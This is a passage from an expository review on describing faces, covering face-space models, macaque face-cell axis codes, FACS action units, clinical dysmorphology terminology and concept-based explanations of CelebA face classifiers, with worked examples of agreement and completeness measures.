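Suppose that faces vary only in width and eye spacing. Face A is one unit wider than average with average eye spacing, which puts it at (1, 0). Face B has average width and eyes one unit further apart than average, which puts it at (0, 1). The distance between them is √2, or about 1.41. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one axis for width and spacing increasing together and another for width increasing while spacing shrinks. A is now at (0.71, 0.71) and B at (0.71, −0.71), but they are still 1.41 apart. English has words for only the first pair of axes, yet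 both pairs predict the same judgements of likeness. If similarity depends only on this distance, no experiment on which faces look alike can show which axes people use, or whether they use any in particular.

Researchers who want actual coordinates for faces often compute them from images. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions in which a collection of face photographs varies most. Moving along one of these directions typically changes many things about a face at once, and the directions aren't chosen for being easy to name.

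The number of dimensions on which faces vary also affects how many terms a vocabulary needs. Valentine and colleagues cite Burton and Vokey's (1998) argument that in a space with many dimensions, very few faces are near the average on all of them. Nearly every face is therefore unusual in some respect, and a vocabulary for telling people apart needs a term for each of those respects. Ten well-chosen words could describe some faces well but capture almost nothing of what distinguishes others.

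Face space remains a model of behaviour. According to *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex* (2023), it is unclear whether and how the brain represents this space.

### The axes of single neurons

Recordings from individual brain cells can address a question that similarity judgements leave open, because a cell that responds to some changes in a face but not others in effect has its own axis. Macaque monkeys have "face patches", small brain areas where many cells respond far more strongly to faces than to anything else.

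Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The code for facial identity in the primate brain*, showed macaques a large set of faces and recorded from cells in these patches. They described each face by fifty numbers, half of which, according to The Scientist's *Primates Use Simple Code to Recognize Faces*, stood for appearance. The others stood for shape. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024) explains the distinction: shape means the positions of landmarks such as the outline, eyes, nose and mouth, and appearance means the pattern of light and dark that is left once differences in shape have been removed. A cell's response then follows a simple formula:

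response = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₅₀f₅₀ + constant

The f values describe the face, and the c values are the cell's weights, which together define its preferred axis. As a toy example, suppose a cell gives nose width a weight of 2 and eye size a weight of −1. A face with a nose one unit wider than average and eyes two units larger changes the response by 2 − 2 = 0, so the cell responds to it as it would to the average face. The cell therefore detects a particular trade-off between nose width and eye size rather than either feature alone.

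The axes in this code need not correspond to words. *Brains encode faces piece by piece*, in Science News, describes them as sets of facial features that change together, and a random mixture of that sort would rarely have a name. But the cells can still carry information about wide noses without any one cell being devoted to them. Chang and Tsao could reconstruct faces accurately from the combined responses of many cells. If those responses determine all fifty numbers, a suitable weighted sum of them can recover a face's value along any other direction in the space, including those that people have words for. The result counts against the idea that the brain builds up a face from nameable features, but people could still perceive and name such features afterwards.

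In a commentary on Chang and Tsao's paper, Rossion and Taubert (2017) reject the claim that it had "cracked the code" of face recognition. They point out that neuroscientists had long proposed that groups of cells identify a face jointly, and that the rival idea of one cell per person was a straw man. *Temporal multiplexing* notes that earlier work had examined the axis code only with unfamiliar faces, whereas people's ability to recognise faces they cannot describe is most striking with friends. A cell's axis may also change, in which case a name for its first axis would be wrong for its second. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) reports that face cells at first respond to faces along the same axis as to other objects, which suits detecting a face, then switch about 100 milliseconds after the image appears to more varied axes, which are better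 for telling faces apart.

Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, obtained a result more encouraging for nameable axes. They trained a β-VAE, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. During training, an extra penalty, whose strength is set by the parameter β, pushes these numbers to vary independently of each other. Researchers call this "disentangling" because each number often ends up controlling one recognisable property, such as the presence of a smile, without anyone specifying which properties to find.

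The researchers compared the network's units with earlier recordings from 159 cells in one face patch of two macaques that had looked at 2,100 faces. They measured whether a single unit could account for a cell's response or whether it took a mixture of many. The β-VAE did better on this measure than every other model they tried, including the hand-built shape-and-appearance description. One cell's responses followed the unit for gender, and another's followed the unit for smiling. When the researchers blended the recorded responses at random, so that each artificial cell was a weighted average of real ones, the match became much worse. As the rotation argument shows, similarity between faces cannot favour one set of axes over another, but the blending test suggests that these cells do have preferred axes, and an algorithm designed to find independent properties finds similar axes.

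To test whether people could name those axes, Higgins and colleagues showed 300 people how the generated face changed as each of eleven units varied, and asked them to choose a label from 17 options, including "none of the above". On average, 32.1% of participants agreed on the most popular label, against a chance level of 11.8%. The best unit reached 70.5% and the worst 10.9%, which is no better than chance. They take this as confirmation that people can interpret the units. The average is better than guessing, but if 32% of people choose the most popular label, two people chosen at random will pick the same label at most about a third of the time. Some of the disagreement could be over words alone, which a multiple-choice question cannot detect.

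The eleven units also leave out much of the face. Only about a tenth of the cells had a single unit that explained more than half as much of the variation in their responses as all fifty numbers of the shape-and-appearance description did. Higgins and colleagues say that their units cannot describe the whole range of faces. They attribute this to the small set of training images, and report that a more suitable set yields at least twice as many units.

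Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, applied the same kind of model to brain scans of people and found that raters could interpret most of its dimensions. Their examples are rotation, lighting and hairstyle. All three are easy to name, but rotation and lighting describe the photograph, and a person can quickly change their hairstyle.

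Chang and Tsao's results suggest that a cell's axis is usually a mixture with no name, while those of Higgins and colleagues suggest that some cells lie close to axes that people can at least partly name. Both can be true, because the fifty-number description captures more of what the cells do overall, while the β-VAE identifies some individual cells with a simpler role. For explanation, this likely means that a few broad properties such as gender and smiling have both a word and something like a cell of their own, while much of what distinguishes one person from another has neither.

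### Likeness to a reference face

We can locate a point in a space by its distances from known points, without naming any axis. On a flat map, the distances to three towns are enough if the towns do not lie on one line. People do something similar when they say a child has her grandfather's mouth.

Kumar and colleagues applied this idea in 2009 with their simile classifiers, which they built alongside detectors for named attributes. The classifiers scored how much regions of a new face, such as the nose or mouth, resembled the same regions of sixty reference people. The system then compared the scores for two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person.

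On *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a standard test at the time, the simile classifiers judged about 84% of pairs correctly. The named attributes also reached about 84%, and the two together reached about 85%. The best earlier method had reached about 78%. Comparing a face with sixty reference people was therefore about as useful to the system as describing it with named attributes. The small gain from combining them suggests that the two methods captured largely the same information, or at least failed on many of the same photographs. Within a few years, networks trained directly to recognise people outperformed both, but the numbers these networks compute are not labelled with words or reference people.

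Similes have a drawback as explanations that the accuracy figures don't measure, because each classifier looks at one region in isolation. The students in Tanaka and Farah's study recognised part of a face less well on its own than in the whole face. Even if a system correctly reports that a stranger's mouth scores high for similarity to a certain actor's, a viewer comparing the two whole faces may see no resemblance.

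## Trained vocabularies for faces: muscle movements and medical terms

Psychologists and doctors have built their own vocabularies for describing faces because everyday language doesn't reliably provide words that different people use in the same way. A psychologist needs such words to compare patients' expressions across two clinics, and a doctor needs them to describe a child with an undiagnosed condition to colleagues abroad.

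### A smile in two action units

The psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System, or FACS, in 1978. Its terms are *action units*, which are visible movements produced by one or more muscles. *Smiling doctor, satisfied patient*, a study of medical students' faces during consultations, gives their number as 44. Each unit has a number and a short name, and a chart in Barrett (2019), *Emotional expressions reconsidered*, lists the muscles behind each one.

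Coders record which action units (AUs) are active in a video, for how long, and how strongly, usually on a five-step scale from A to E. When a muscle pulls the corners of the lips upwards, they record AU 12, the "lip corner puller", rather than "smiling". If the muscle around the eye also tightens and lifts the cheeks, they add AU 6, the "cheek raiser". *Facial Affective Behavior in Borderline Personality Disorder Indicating Two Different Clusters* classifies 6 + 12 as a "felt" smile and 12 alone as a "social" one. This classification is a separate, interpretive step, and a coder who rejects it can still score the units. *Structural neuroanatomy of human facial behaviors* notes that an action unit may or may not signal an emotion.

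AU 6 and AU 12 are easy to confuse because a broad smile pushes the cheeks up even if the muscle around the eye does nothing. A similar confusion probably explains why CelebA's labellers marked smiling people as having high cheekbones. The updated FACS manual addresses the problem by setting stricter criteria for AU 6 when AU 12 is also present, according to *Children's Nonverbal Displays of Winning and Losing*.

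To become certified, coders must pass an exam given by the system's developers. Laboratories may also set their own requirements. In *Smiling in time*, a study of infants' smiles that did not use the full system, coders could work alone only after they had agreed closely enough with a senior colleague.

### How well certified coders agree

Researchers often report agreement between coders as kappa, which allows for chance:

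kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 90% of video frames but would agree on 80% by chance because the unit is rare, kappa is 0.10/0.20, or 0.5. As with CelebA's rare attributes, the correction for chance matters because most units are absent from most frames. *Smiling doctor, satisfied patient* reports 90.5% agreement using a formula without this correction, so its figure isn't comparable with a kappa of 0.9.

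*A psychometric evaluation of the Facial Action Coding System* (Sayette, Cohn and colleagues, 2001) found good to excellent reliability for individual units overall when two certified coders scored people reacting to smells, social stress or reminders of smoking. Other studies show that some units are much harder to score consistently than others. For children's smiles, the intraclass correlation, a relative of kappa for graded scores, was 0.83 on AU 6 and 0.86 on AU 12. In *Naturalistic Emotion Decoding From Facial Action Sets*, two coders reached an average kappa of 0.66 frame by frame, but only 0.21 to 0.40 on AU 20, the "lip stretcher".

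In *Mapping spontaneous facial expression in people with Parkinson’s disease*, AU 14, the "dimpler", was the only unit on which the coders fell short of acceptable agreement, so they settled its scores by consensus. The study's average kappa of 0.74 includes those scores and therefore somewhat overstates how well the coders agreed. Stretched lips and dimples probably change the face less than a smile does. Defining a term by a muscle gives coders something definite to look for, but they still have to be able to see the movement.

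These figures are not much higher than CelebA's, but they come from a stricter test. One minus the inconsistency score of Wu and colleagues is essentially a kappa, which for CelebA's duplicate photographs is 0.58 for "pointy nose" and 0.86 for "high cheekbones". The same labeller may have marked both copies, whereas the FACS coders were different people and had to match on timing as well. Wu and colleagues' two new annotators had only the words "high cheekbones" to go by and agreed no more often than coin tosses would, whereas FACS coders share a manual even if they have never worked together.

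### Emotion networks that name action units

Coding by hand is slow, so an explanation of an emotion classifier would normally need software to detect the units. Such detectors use facial anatomy. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), a review, describes some that examine only the part of the face where a unit appears and others that model which units occur together or exclude each other.

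Detectors of facial muscle movements still make many mistakes. *UAU-Net* (2026) presents a detector with average F1 scores of 66.8% and 66.6% on two standard datasets. F1 combines the share of reported movements that are real with the share of real movements the detector finds, so a detector that got two thirds on both would score about 67%. The best earlier systems scored only 0.2 to 0.3 points lower, and the paper describes performance on these datasets as approaching saturation.

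Even a correct list of action units may not explain the classifier's answer. *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) trained a network to sort faces into eight emotion classes, with 91.13% accuracy on validation images. It then trained a second output of the same network to identify which of 15 action units were active, and converted the results into text such as "nose wrinkler". This output was right at least 96.33% of the time, so the network's internal representation contains information about the units. But the network doesn't use this output to classify the emotion, so the text may name movements that didn't affect the classification.

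*Facial-R1* (2025) describes a system that reasons about emotions in terms of facial cues, including action units. On RAF-DB, a standard collection of faces labelled by emotion, it reached 92.1% accuracy, against 93.4% for FMAE, a specialised model that does not have to explain its answers. Requiring an explanation therefore reduced accuracy only slightly. However, the system receives the whole photograph and may also use other information in it, so the 92.1% cannot be credited to action units alone. Measuring how complete the vocabulary is would require testing a classifier that receives only the action units.

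In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, three certified coders scored 604 photographs. As the title indicates, actors do not use one fixed combination of movements for each emotion. An explanation such as "Happy, because AU 6 and AU 12" may therefore describe a classifier accurately but still be a poor description of happiness.

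### Long faces and prominent cheekbones

FACS describes facial movements, so any two people whose faces are at rest have the same empty description. Specialists in dysmorphology, the branch of medicine that studies unusual body form, also need words for the shape of the face, because many genetic conditions alter it.

In the mid-2000s, a group of 34 clinicians set out to standardise these words. According to their introduction, reprinted in Şahin (2015), *Elements of Morfology*, they planned to define all 683 terms in a widely used medical database, then decided to begin with the head, face, hands and feet. Each entry has a preferred term, a definition, and notes on synonyms and words to avoid. The group defined terms by measurement wherever possible and added photographs of mild and severe cases.

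The head and face section of *Elements of Morphology* (Allanson, Cunniff and colleagues, 2009) defines a face as "long" if its height is more than two standard deviations above the mean. The examiner measures the height with sliding calipers, from just above the deepest point of the nasal root to the lower edge of the jaw. An examiner without calipers may use a second definition, an apparent increase in height, but Allanson and colleagues warn that a narrow face can look long. *An introduction to standardized clinical nomenclature for dysmorphic features* (Biesecker, 2010) therefore asks doctors to report which kind of definition they used. For telecanthus, a wide gap between the inner corners of the eyes, they should write either "subjective" or the measurement, for example 3.9 cm.

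"Cheekbone prominence" has no measured version. The definition refers to an enlarged part of a particular bone below the eye, which the examiner judges by looking. The term is close to CelebA's "high cheekbones", but here the patient must hold the head level and the face neutral, with the lips lightly touching, so that a smile is not mistaken for prominent cheekbones. The instructions include no threshold for how prominent the cheekbones must be.

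The group also split up terms that cover several features, such as "large nose", which can mean a prominent nose, a wide ridge, a prominent tip or a broad base. Wu and colleagues' annotators had only "big nose", and may sometimes have disagreed because they were judging different parts of the nose. Allanson and colleagues dropped "prematurely aged face" because they regard it as a conclusion that doctors draw from thin skin, visible veins, wrinkles, changes in pigment and a loss of fat under the skin. An explanation of a perceived-age classifier could start from that list. The group kept "coarse face" because they found it useful, though they conceded that it conveys an overall impression.

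### Clinicians looking at the same photographs

Studies of agreement between clinicians mostly use scoring scales for a single condition, so they test the standard definitions only indirectly. In *A 2D Photo Score for Phenotypic Severity in Unilateral Coronal Synostosis Patients*, 20 raters from expert centres scored 60 sets of photographs of people with a skull seam that had closed too early on one side. Agreement (kappa) was 0.56 for hollowing at the temples, 0.53 for forehead shape and 0.41 for overall appearance.

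That pattern supports breaking impressions into parts, but a similar study of another skull seam does not. In *A Photo Score For Aesthetic Outcome In Sagittal Synostosis*, surgeons agreed moderately on the overall appearance and less well on several specific features, including hollow temples. Raters can agree more on the same term in one group of patients than in another, perhaps because the feature is more obvious in the first group.

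Photographs may also not show everything a doctor sees in person. *Reliable classification of facial phenotypic variation in craniofacial microsomia* compared ratings from photographs with those from physical examinations. Raw agreement exceeded 80% for all 15 feature categories, but the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.85 for dermoids (benign growths) to below 0.17 for eye socket size. It was also below 0.17 for tongue abnormalities, although these need not be a matter of degree.

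Clinicians from different places may have learned different standards. In *Facial dysmorphism is influenced by ethnic background of the patient*, Lumaka, Cosemans and colleagues asked five African and five European clinicians to judge photographs of 127 Central African patients with intellectual disability. The clinicians rated each face as a whole, choosing normal, uncertain or clearly dysmorphic (unusual in form). Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.29 between the two groups. The African clinicians answered "clearly dysmorphic" 290 times and the Europeans 222 times.

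The ratings alone can't establish Lumaka and colleagues' conclusion that the European clinicians were less able to recognise unusual features in African faces. The African clinicians may simply have had a lower threshold for calling a feature unusual, and both groups' scores followed the number of minor anomalies found on examination about equally well. Measuring the faces wouldn't have settled the matter either, because "two standard deviations above the mean" has no definite meaning without an established mean, and the group behind the standard terms acknowledges a severe lack of measurements from non-white populations.

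### Networks that suggest a syndrome

Geneticists also use networks that propose a diagnosis from a photograph. The version of Face2Gene that Lumaka and colleagues tested in 2015 analyzed parts of the face separately as well as the whole, and returned a ranked list of syndromes with a heat map for each. DeepGestalt, a deep network from the company behind Face2Gene, followed in 2019. A later system, GestaltMatcher, represents each face as a point in a space and looks for patients with nearby points, so it can match people whose conditions were absent from its training data. As in Valentine's face space, the distances can be used without naming the axes.

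Lumaka and colleagues' test of Face2Gene shows why a doctor might want names for the facial features the software uses. At first, Face2Gene listed Down syndrome among its ten best matches for 16 of 20 Flemish patients who had it, but for only 7 of 19 African patients. After further training on 55 African patients with the syndrome and 55 without, it did so for 18 of the 19. It also listed Down syndrome for 46 of 54 African patients who did not have it, up from none. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few African patients with other diagnoses. The software had learned to respond to something that was not specific to Down syndrome, and the heat maps did not provide a name for it.

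Duong, Johny and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of clinical geneticist and computer visual attention in assessing genetic conditions*, compared the parts of a face that a neural network relies on with the parts people look at. They trained their own classifier because the code and data behind the commercial tools are hard to obtain. To find the regions it relied on, they blanked out one small square of the photograph at a time and measured how much the probability of the correct diagnosis fell. They also tracked the eye movements of 22 clinicians and 22 non-clinicians viewing 16 faces, ten of them with a genetic condition, for seven seconds each.

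The researchers then measured the overlap between two maps as the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. The overlap averaged 0.15 between the network's regions and those of clinicians who had correctly recognised that a face showed a condition. It was 0.47 between successful clinicians and successful non-clinicians.

An overlap of 0.15 is low, but higher than expected by chance. Duong and colleagues trimmed the network's map to the same size as the clinicians', about 7% of the face. With equal areas, a score of 0.15 means that the two maps share roughly a quarter of their area, whereas two regions placed at random would share about 7%. The comparison with 0.47 is loose, because the researchers did not equalise the areas of the human maps and included unaffected faces. People can also look at one thing while relying on another. Duong and colleagues mention that an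 expert may spot the decisive sign at once and spend the remaining seconds checking elsewhere.

Comparing the network's regions with the named features would have been more useful for a concept-based explanation. One of the researchers had outlined the features that a medical database lists for each condition, such as unusual eyebrows. The team used these outlines only to study people's gaze, and found no pattern that distinguished the groups. Even a close match with the network's regions would have linked its decision to an area of the face, not to a medical term.

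A stronger test would change one property and keep the rest of the face the same. *Approximating facial expression effects on diagnostic accuracy via generative AI* ran this kind of test on clinicians. One group saw a generated copy of a patient's face with its original expression, another saw the same face with the smile altered, and both chose among four syndromes or "unaffected". Running the same test on a network, but altering slanted eyes or a long face instead of the smile, could show whether the network depends on a property that has a medical name.

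### What it takes to build a term, and what gets left out

The most dependable terms in both vocabularies refer to a muscle contraction or a distance that calipers can measure, both of which exist regardless of anyone's opinion of the face. People use a manual to settle doubtful cases, as with Wu and colleagues' definition of open mouths, and are trained to follow it. No study here separates the effects of the physical basis, the manual and the training. The weak results for the lip stretcher suggest that even all three together do not make a term dependable when the visible sign is slight.

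The makers of these vocabularies also chose which terms to include. The clinicians deleted or split words that didn't fit their format, so the success of the remaining terms doesn't show that any word describing a face would work as well if a manual defined it. Coining words for a network's features poses a further difficulty, because nobody knows in advance whether such a feature corresponds to a muscle or a bone.

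Trained vocabularies take a long time to apply. The coder in *Smiling doctor, satisfied patient* needed about 20 hours for a single seven-minute consultation, or nearly three hours per minute of video. Cohn and Sayette (2010), in *Spontaneous facial expression in a small group can be automatically measured*, add that manual coding is difficult to standardise. In medicine, according to the University of Florida's teaching page *Facial Dysmorphology*, doctors in a busy clinic often judge by eye alone instead of taking measurements.

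The reader of an explanation must also learn the terms. NIH's *Elements of Morphology* (2009), the project's website, gives the medical definitions, which the group tried to write so that a medical student could follow them. A woman who asks why a classifier labeled her as young has not been trained in these terms. If the answer mentions a "cheek raiser", she will probably interpret it in the everyday sense, without knowing the rule that separates it from a broad smile.

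The medical terms also give little information about ordinary faces. Some gaps are accidental. For example, *BCL11B-related disease* found no adequate standard term for thin eyebrows. But the cut-off at two standard deviations excludes most people by design. If face height follows a bell curve, about 95 people in 100 have neither a long face nor a short one, so these terms cannot distinguish them. Measurements could, but the explanation would then consist of figures in millimetres. The measurements also miss a good deal, because the standard landmarks are few and unevenly spread across the face, according to *Facial modeling and measurement based upon homologous topographical features*.

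Any face can be sorted into broad categories, but people find the categories hard to apply. In *Analysis of reliability, accuracy, sensitivity and predictive value of a subjective method*, 20 raters sorted photographs of 52 adults into a few facial patterns, including "long face" and "short face". They matched the reference classification 62.8% of the time (66.4% for experienced raters and 58.2% for inexperienced ones).

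## Explaining an attractiveness classifier with 39 other labels

People can understand everyday labels such as CelebA's without training, but these labels might cover only part of what a network does, even where people agree on them. In *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018) tried to measure the part the labels leave out. They trained a network to predict all forty CelebA attributes and picked one as the target. Then they trained a second model, the explainer, to reproduce the network's score for the target from its scores for the other 39.

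### A score rebuilt from 39 others

The explainer approximates the target's score by a weighted sum:

ŷ ≈ α₁(I)·y₁ + α₂(I)·y₂ + … + α₃₉(I)·y₃₉ + b

Here I is the photograph, and ŷ is the network's score for the target, such as "attractive". Each y is the network's score for one of the other attributes, and is negative if the network predicts that the attribute is absent. Each α is the weight that the explainer gives that attribute for this photograph, and b is a constant. Each attribute contributes α times y. If "goatee" scores −4 and has a weight of −0.5, it contributes +2 to "attractive", so the lack of a goatee raises the score.

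Training minimizes the squared difference between the explainer's sum and the network's score. It doesn't use the correct labels, because Chen and colleagues wanted the explainer to copy the network even where the network is wrong.

The four targets describe the face as a whole, and were chosen on the grounds that local properties can usually describe a global one but not the reverse. But for each target, the other 39 labels aren't all local. For example, "young" can be used to explain "attractive", and vice versa.

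| Target | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the explainer | Loss in points | Relative deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 81.5% | 74.9% | 6.6 | 0.096 |
| Young | 88.3% | 82.0% | 6.3 | 0.088 |
| Heavy make-up | 92.3% | 88.9% | 3.4 | 0.064 |
| Male | 98.7% | 97.7% | 1.0 | 0.052 |

Relative deviation is the average difference between the two scores, divided by the range from the network's lowest score to its highest. If the scores for "attractive" ran from −10 to 10, a relative deviation of 0.096 would mean the explainer was off by 1.92 on average.

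The pattern is plausible because CelebA has many labels that are associated with "male", including several for facial hair. For age, it has little beyond gray hair and bags under the eyes, and no label for wrinkles.

Accuracy here means agreement with CelebA's labels, which are disputed for "attractive", so it is a weak guide to how often the explainer agrees with the network. The network is wrong on 18.5% of faces and the explainer on 25.1%. The two could disagree on as few as 6.6% of faces, if the explainer repeats all the network's mistakes and adds its own, or as many as 43.6%, if they never make the same mistake.

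### Animals and their parts

Chen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on networks that recognise six kinds of animal, using parts such as heads and legs as the concepts. Average accuracy across the animals fell by 1.3, 0.6 and 0.1 points for three network designs and rose by 0.2 points for the fourth. Relative deviations ranged from 0.039 to 0.046. Object parts therefore seem to explain animal classifiers almost fully, and better than labels explain face classifiers.

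But the two experiments also differ in how their concepts relate to the score being explained. The researchers had trained the animal networks so that each filter (a unit that looks for one pattern across the image) in the last filter layer responded to a single part of the animal. They then named each filter based on what activated it. The animal networks compute their score from these filters, so anything that influences the score must pass through them. The face network calculates its 39 other scores alongside the attractiveness score, which doesn't depend on them. The animal explainers also had 256 or 512 filters instead of 39 labels.

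Some networks lost more accuracy than the averages show. For one of the horse networks, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.6%, nearly as large a drop as for "young".

Because the dog experiment used filters, Chen and colleagues could also check its explanations. They switched off the filters for one part at a time and compared the drop in the score with the contribution the explainer had assigned to that part. The average error was about 9% of the average score, but 18% for the eyes. They report no such check for faces, so we don't know whether the contribution of "goatee" reflects anything the network does.

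### Weights that depend on the photograph

A second network calculates new weights for each photograph. In the conference version of the paper, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that this network is a black box and that the explainer as a whole is not a linear model. They argue that adding up named contributions still makes the explanation highly transparent. They vary the weights because a network may rely on the head to classify a standing bird but more on the wings to classify a flying one.

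This flexibility makes the loss of accuracy hard to interpret. Suppose the vocabulary contained only "wearing hat", and two hatless women both scored −2 on it. The network gives one of them 6 for "attractive" and the other −3. With b at zero, weights of −3 and 1.5 reproduce both scores. According to the explanation, not wearing a hat added 6 points to one woman's score and subtracted 3 from the other's. Since the women don't differ in this respect, all the information about attractiveness is in the weights.

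The weight network has 152 layers, so it could learn a good deal about attractiveness. In the animal experiment, its input was the original network's internal representation of the image, and Chen and colleagues used the same design for faces. If the weight network received the same kind of input for faces, it could compute the target score from that input alone. A perfectly trained explainer could then have matched the original network's score with almost any set of labels.

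Information in the weights makes the 6.6-point gap for "attractive" smaller, and imperfect training makes it larger, so the gap is neither an upper nor a lower limit on what the labels fail to convey. Chen and colleagues attribute the gap to the limits of the concepts, citing their finding that the explainer copied the network better when they gave it more attributes, chosen at random. But that improvement could also occur because a sum with more terms is easier to fit.

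They did guard against a related problem, in which the explainer relies on a few concepts and ignores the rest. Early in training, a penalty keeps the weights close to rough estimates of how the target's score changes when a concept's score rises. The penalty then fades, so it does little to stop the final weights from carrying extra information. For faces, it raised average accuracy only from 85.6% to 85.9%. With or without it, the explanations were long to read, because the contributions were spread about as widely as if some 25 of the 39 attributes had shared them equally (assuming that the paper's entropy figures use natural logarithms).

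### Completeness with a single label

The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues avoids the problem with the hat. It also uses a second network, but that network receives only the concept scores, not the photograph, so it cannot add information that the scores lack. Information can still leak through the concept scores, and poor training can still make the completeness score too low.

Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* that explaining a yes-or-no classifier with a single yes-or-no concept requires only counting, with no training. They compare the concept with the network's answers instead of the correct labels, so the comparison includes the network's mistakes.

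Suppose a network calls 500 of 1,000 faces attractive. Of the 400 faces with lipstick it calls 320 attractive, and of the 600 without lipstick it calls 180 attractive. Someone who knows only whether a face has lipstick does best by guessing "attractive" if it does and "not attractive" if it doesn't. This matches the network on 320 + 420 = 740 faces. Guessing without any information matches it on 500, and the full network matches itself on all 1,000, so:

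completeness = (0.74 − 0.50) / (1.00 − 0.50) = 0.48

A high score for a concept doesn't show that the network uses that concept. The result for lipstick would be the same if the network ignored lips and responded to eye make-up, which people who wear lipstick also tend to wear.

Completeness also measures only one kind of importance. In the example, 80% of faces with lipstick are called attractive, but only 64% of the faces called attractive have lipstick. The first figure concerns whether lipstick is sufficient for the answer, and the second whether it is necessary. Feng and colleagues connect completeness with sufficiency and show that, under certain assumptions, tests with concept activation vectors are closer to measuring necessity.

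Completeness also depends on the baseline accuracy assumed for guessing. CelebA labels about three quarters of its faces "young", so always answering "young" is right about 75% of the time. Applying the completeness formula to Chen and colleagues' accuracies with a 50% baseline gives (82.0 − 50) / (88.3 − 50), or 0.84, for "young", and 0.79 for "attractive". With a 75% baseline, the score for "young" falls to (82.0 − 75) / (88.3 − 75), or 0.53. The score for "attractive" hardly changes, because CelebA applies that label to about half its faces. These results suggest that the labels do worse on age than the raw loss of 6.3 points implies, although they aren't true completeness scores, since the weights may carry information of their own.

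Yeh and colleagues also divide completeness among the concepts by averaging what each one adds over every order in which the concepts could be added to the vocabulary. In the example, lipstick alone has a completeness of 0.48. If heavy make-up alone had 0.50 and the two together had 0.54, lipstick would add 0.48 when it came first and 0.04 when it came second, so its share would be 0.26. Adding a similar label to the list would therefore nearly halve lipstick's importance, even though the network stayed the same.

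### Choosing the list by hand

Most explanations of CelebA classifiers use far fewer than 39 labels. In *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*, Luss, Chen and colleagues (2020) use eleven attributes to explain a network that sorts faces by age, sex and smiling. They chose these partly from earlier studies and partly by considering what might be relevant. Five describe hair, two describe make-up, and the others are high cheekbones, narrow eyes, oval face and bags under the eyes.

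The method generates a version of the photograph that the network classifies differently, adding as few of the eleven attributes as possible. The explanation then lists what the original face lacked. For one woman, adding "oval face" changes the network's classification from young to old, so the explanation for "young" is that her face isn't oval. "Oval face" is one of the labels annotators agree on least.

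Luss and colleagues left out the label "smiling" because it would be useless to explain that a face is smiling because it is smiling. None of the remaining labels describes the shape of the mouth, so the method explains two unsmiling faces by a lack of high cheekbones or of an oval face. But when the method searches for the smallest pieces of a photograph that are enough to produce the network's answer, the pieces for smiling faces include part of the smile, so the network probably does use the mouth.

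Participants in a 200-person study found these contrastive explanations more useful than heat maps. Such ratings don't reveal what is missing from the list, because participants can judge only the terms they see.

By contrast, *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) explains a classifier for smiling women with nine attributes, including "male" and "smile". It reports an average fidelity to the network of 97.3% over 30 test images. High fidelity is to be expected when the attributes include the ones that define the class, but the explanation doesn't show what in an image leads the network to detect a smile.

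### Grey hair and the rest of looking old

*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) selects labels by how strongly they correlate with the target. It explains one classifier for "young" and another for "attractive", both with accuracies above 80%. An image generator changes one attribute in a photograph, and the researchers measure how often the classifier's answer changes with it, which they call the probability of sufficiency. A causal model specifies which attributes affect others, so that making a person old can also turn their hair grey. The researchers built this model partly from the data and partly by asking a large language model which attribute in a pair was likely to be the cause.

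Among faces without grey hair that were classified as young, adding grey hair changed the classification to old in 31.8% of cases. The figure was 58.0% for men and 18.1% for women. Adding glasses changed the classification in only 0.2% of cases and removing make-up never did, although both features were on the list because of correlation. Bjøru and colleagues caution that the generated images with grey hair were of lower quality, which may have affected the results.

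Switching the "young" label to old changed the classifier's answer in 97.2% of cases. The figure was still 96.6% when the researchers treated the attributes as independent, so that hair colour and glasses stayed as they were. Nearly everything that makes a face look old to this classifier must therefore be in the other changes that the generator makes, such as wrinkles and bags under the eyes. The vocabulary's only name for these changes is "young". CelebA does have a label for bags under the eyes, but the vocabulary did not include it.

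For "attractive", the researchers compared their method with a test based on concept activation vectors. That test measures the share of faces for which a tiny step in the concept's direction raises the score. The table covers faces the classifier labeled unattractive, and the columns for changed answers include only young people.

| Change | Answer changed, women | Answer changed, men | Score rises, women | Score rises, men |
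|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove big nose | 57.4% | 14.7% | 74.5% | 71.4% |
| Add pointy nose | 35.0% | 30.6% | 66.0% | 64.6% |
| Add smile | 24.2% | 18.1% | 64.2% | 58.8% |
| Add five o'clock shadow | 13.9% | 11.7% | 25.6% | 25.1% |
| Add arched eyebrows | 3.4% | 0.3% | 99.5% | 97.7% |
| Remove arched eyebrows | 8.5% | 21.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Remove bushy eyebrows | 0% | 0% | 83.5% | 79.6% |

The figures for adding arched eyebrows could both be right if adding them raises nearly every score but seldom by enough to change the classification. The figures for removing them are harder to reconcile, because removal led the classifier to label a fifth of the men attractive, while the other test found that it lowers the score for almost everyone. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the concept activation vector for arched eyebrows also captures attributes that often appear with them in the photographs.

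Their own method may have a similar problem, since the generator learned from the same photographs. Oddly, adding stubble changed the classifier's answer to "attractive" for 13.9% of the women. The researchers acknowledge that the generator may also make small, unintended changes to a person's apparent age, and that it may change an unlisted attribute when it is supposed to change a listed one. Removing bushy eyebrows changed no answers, so redrawing a face doesn't always make it more attractive to the classifier, but that test used different faces.

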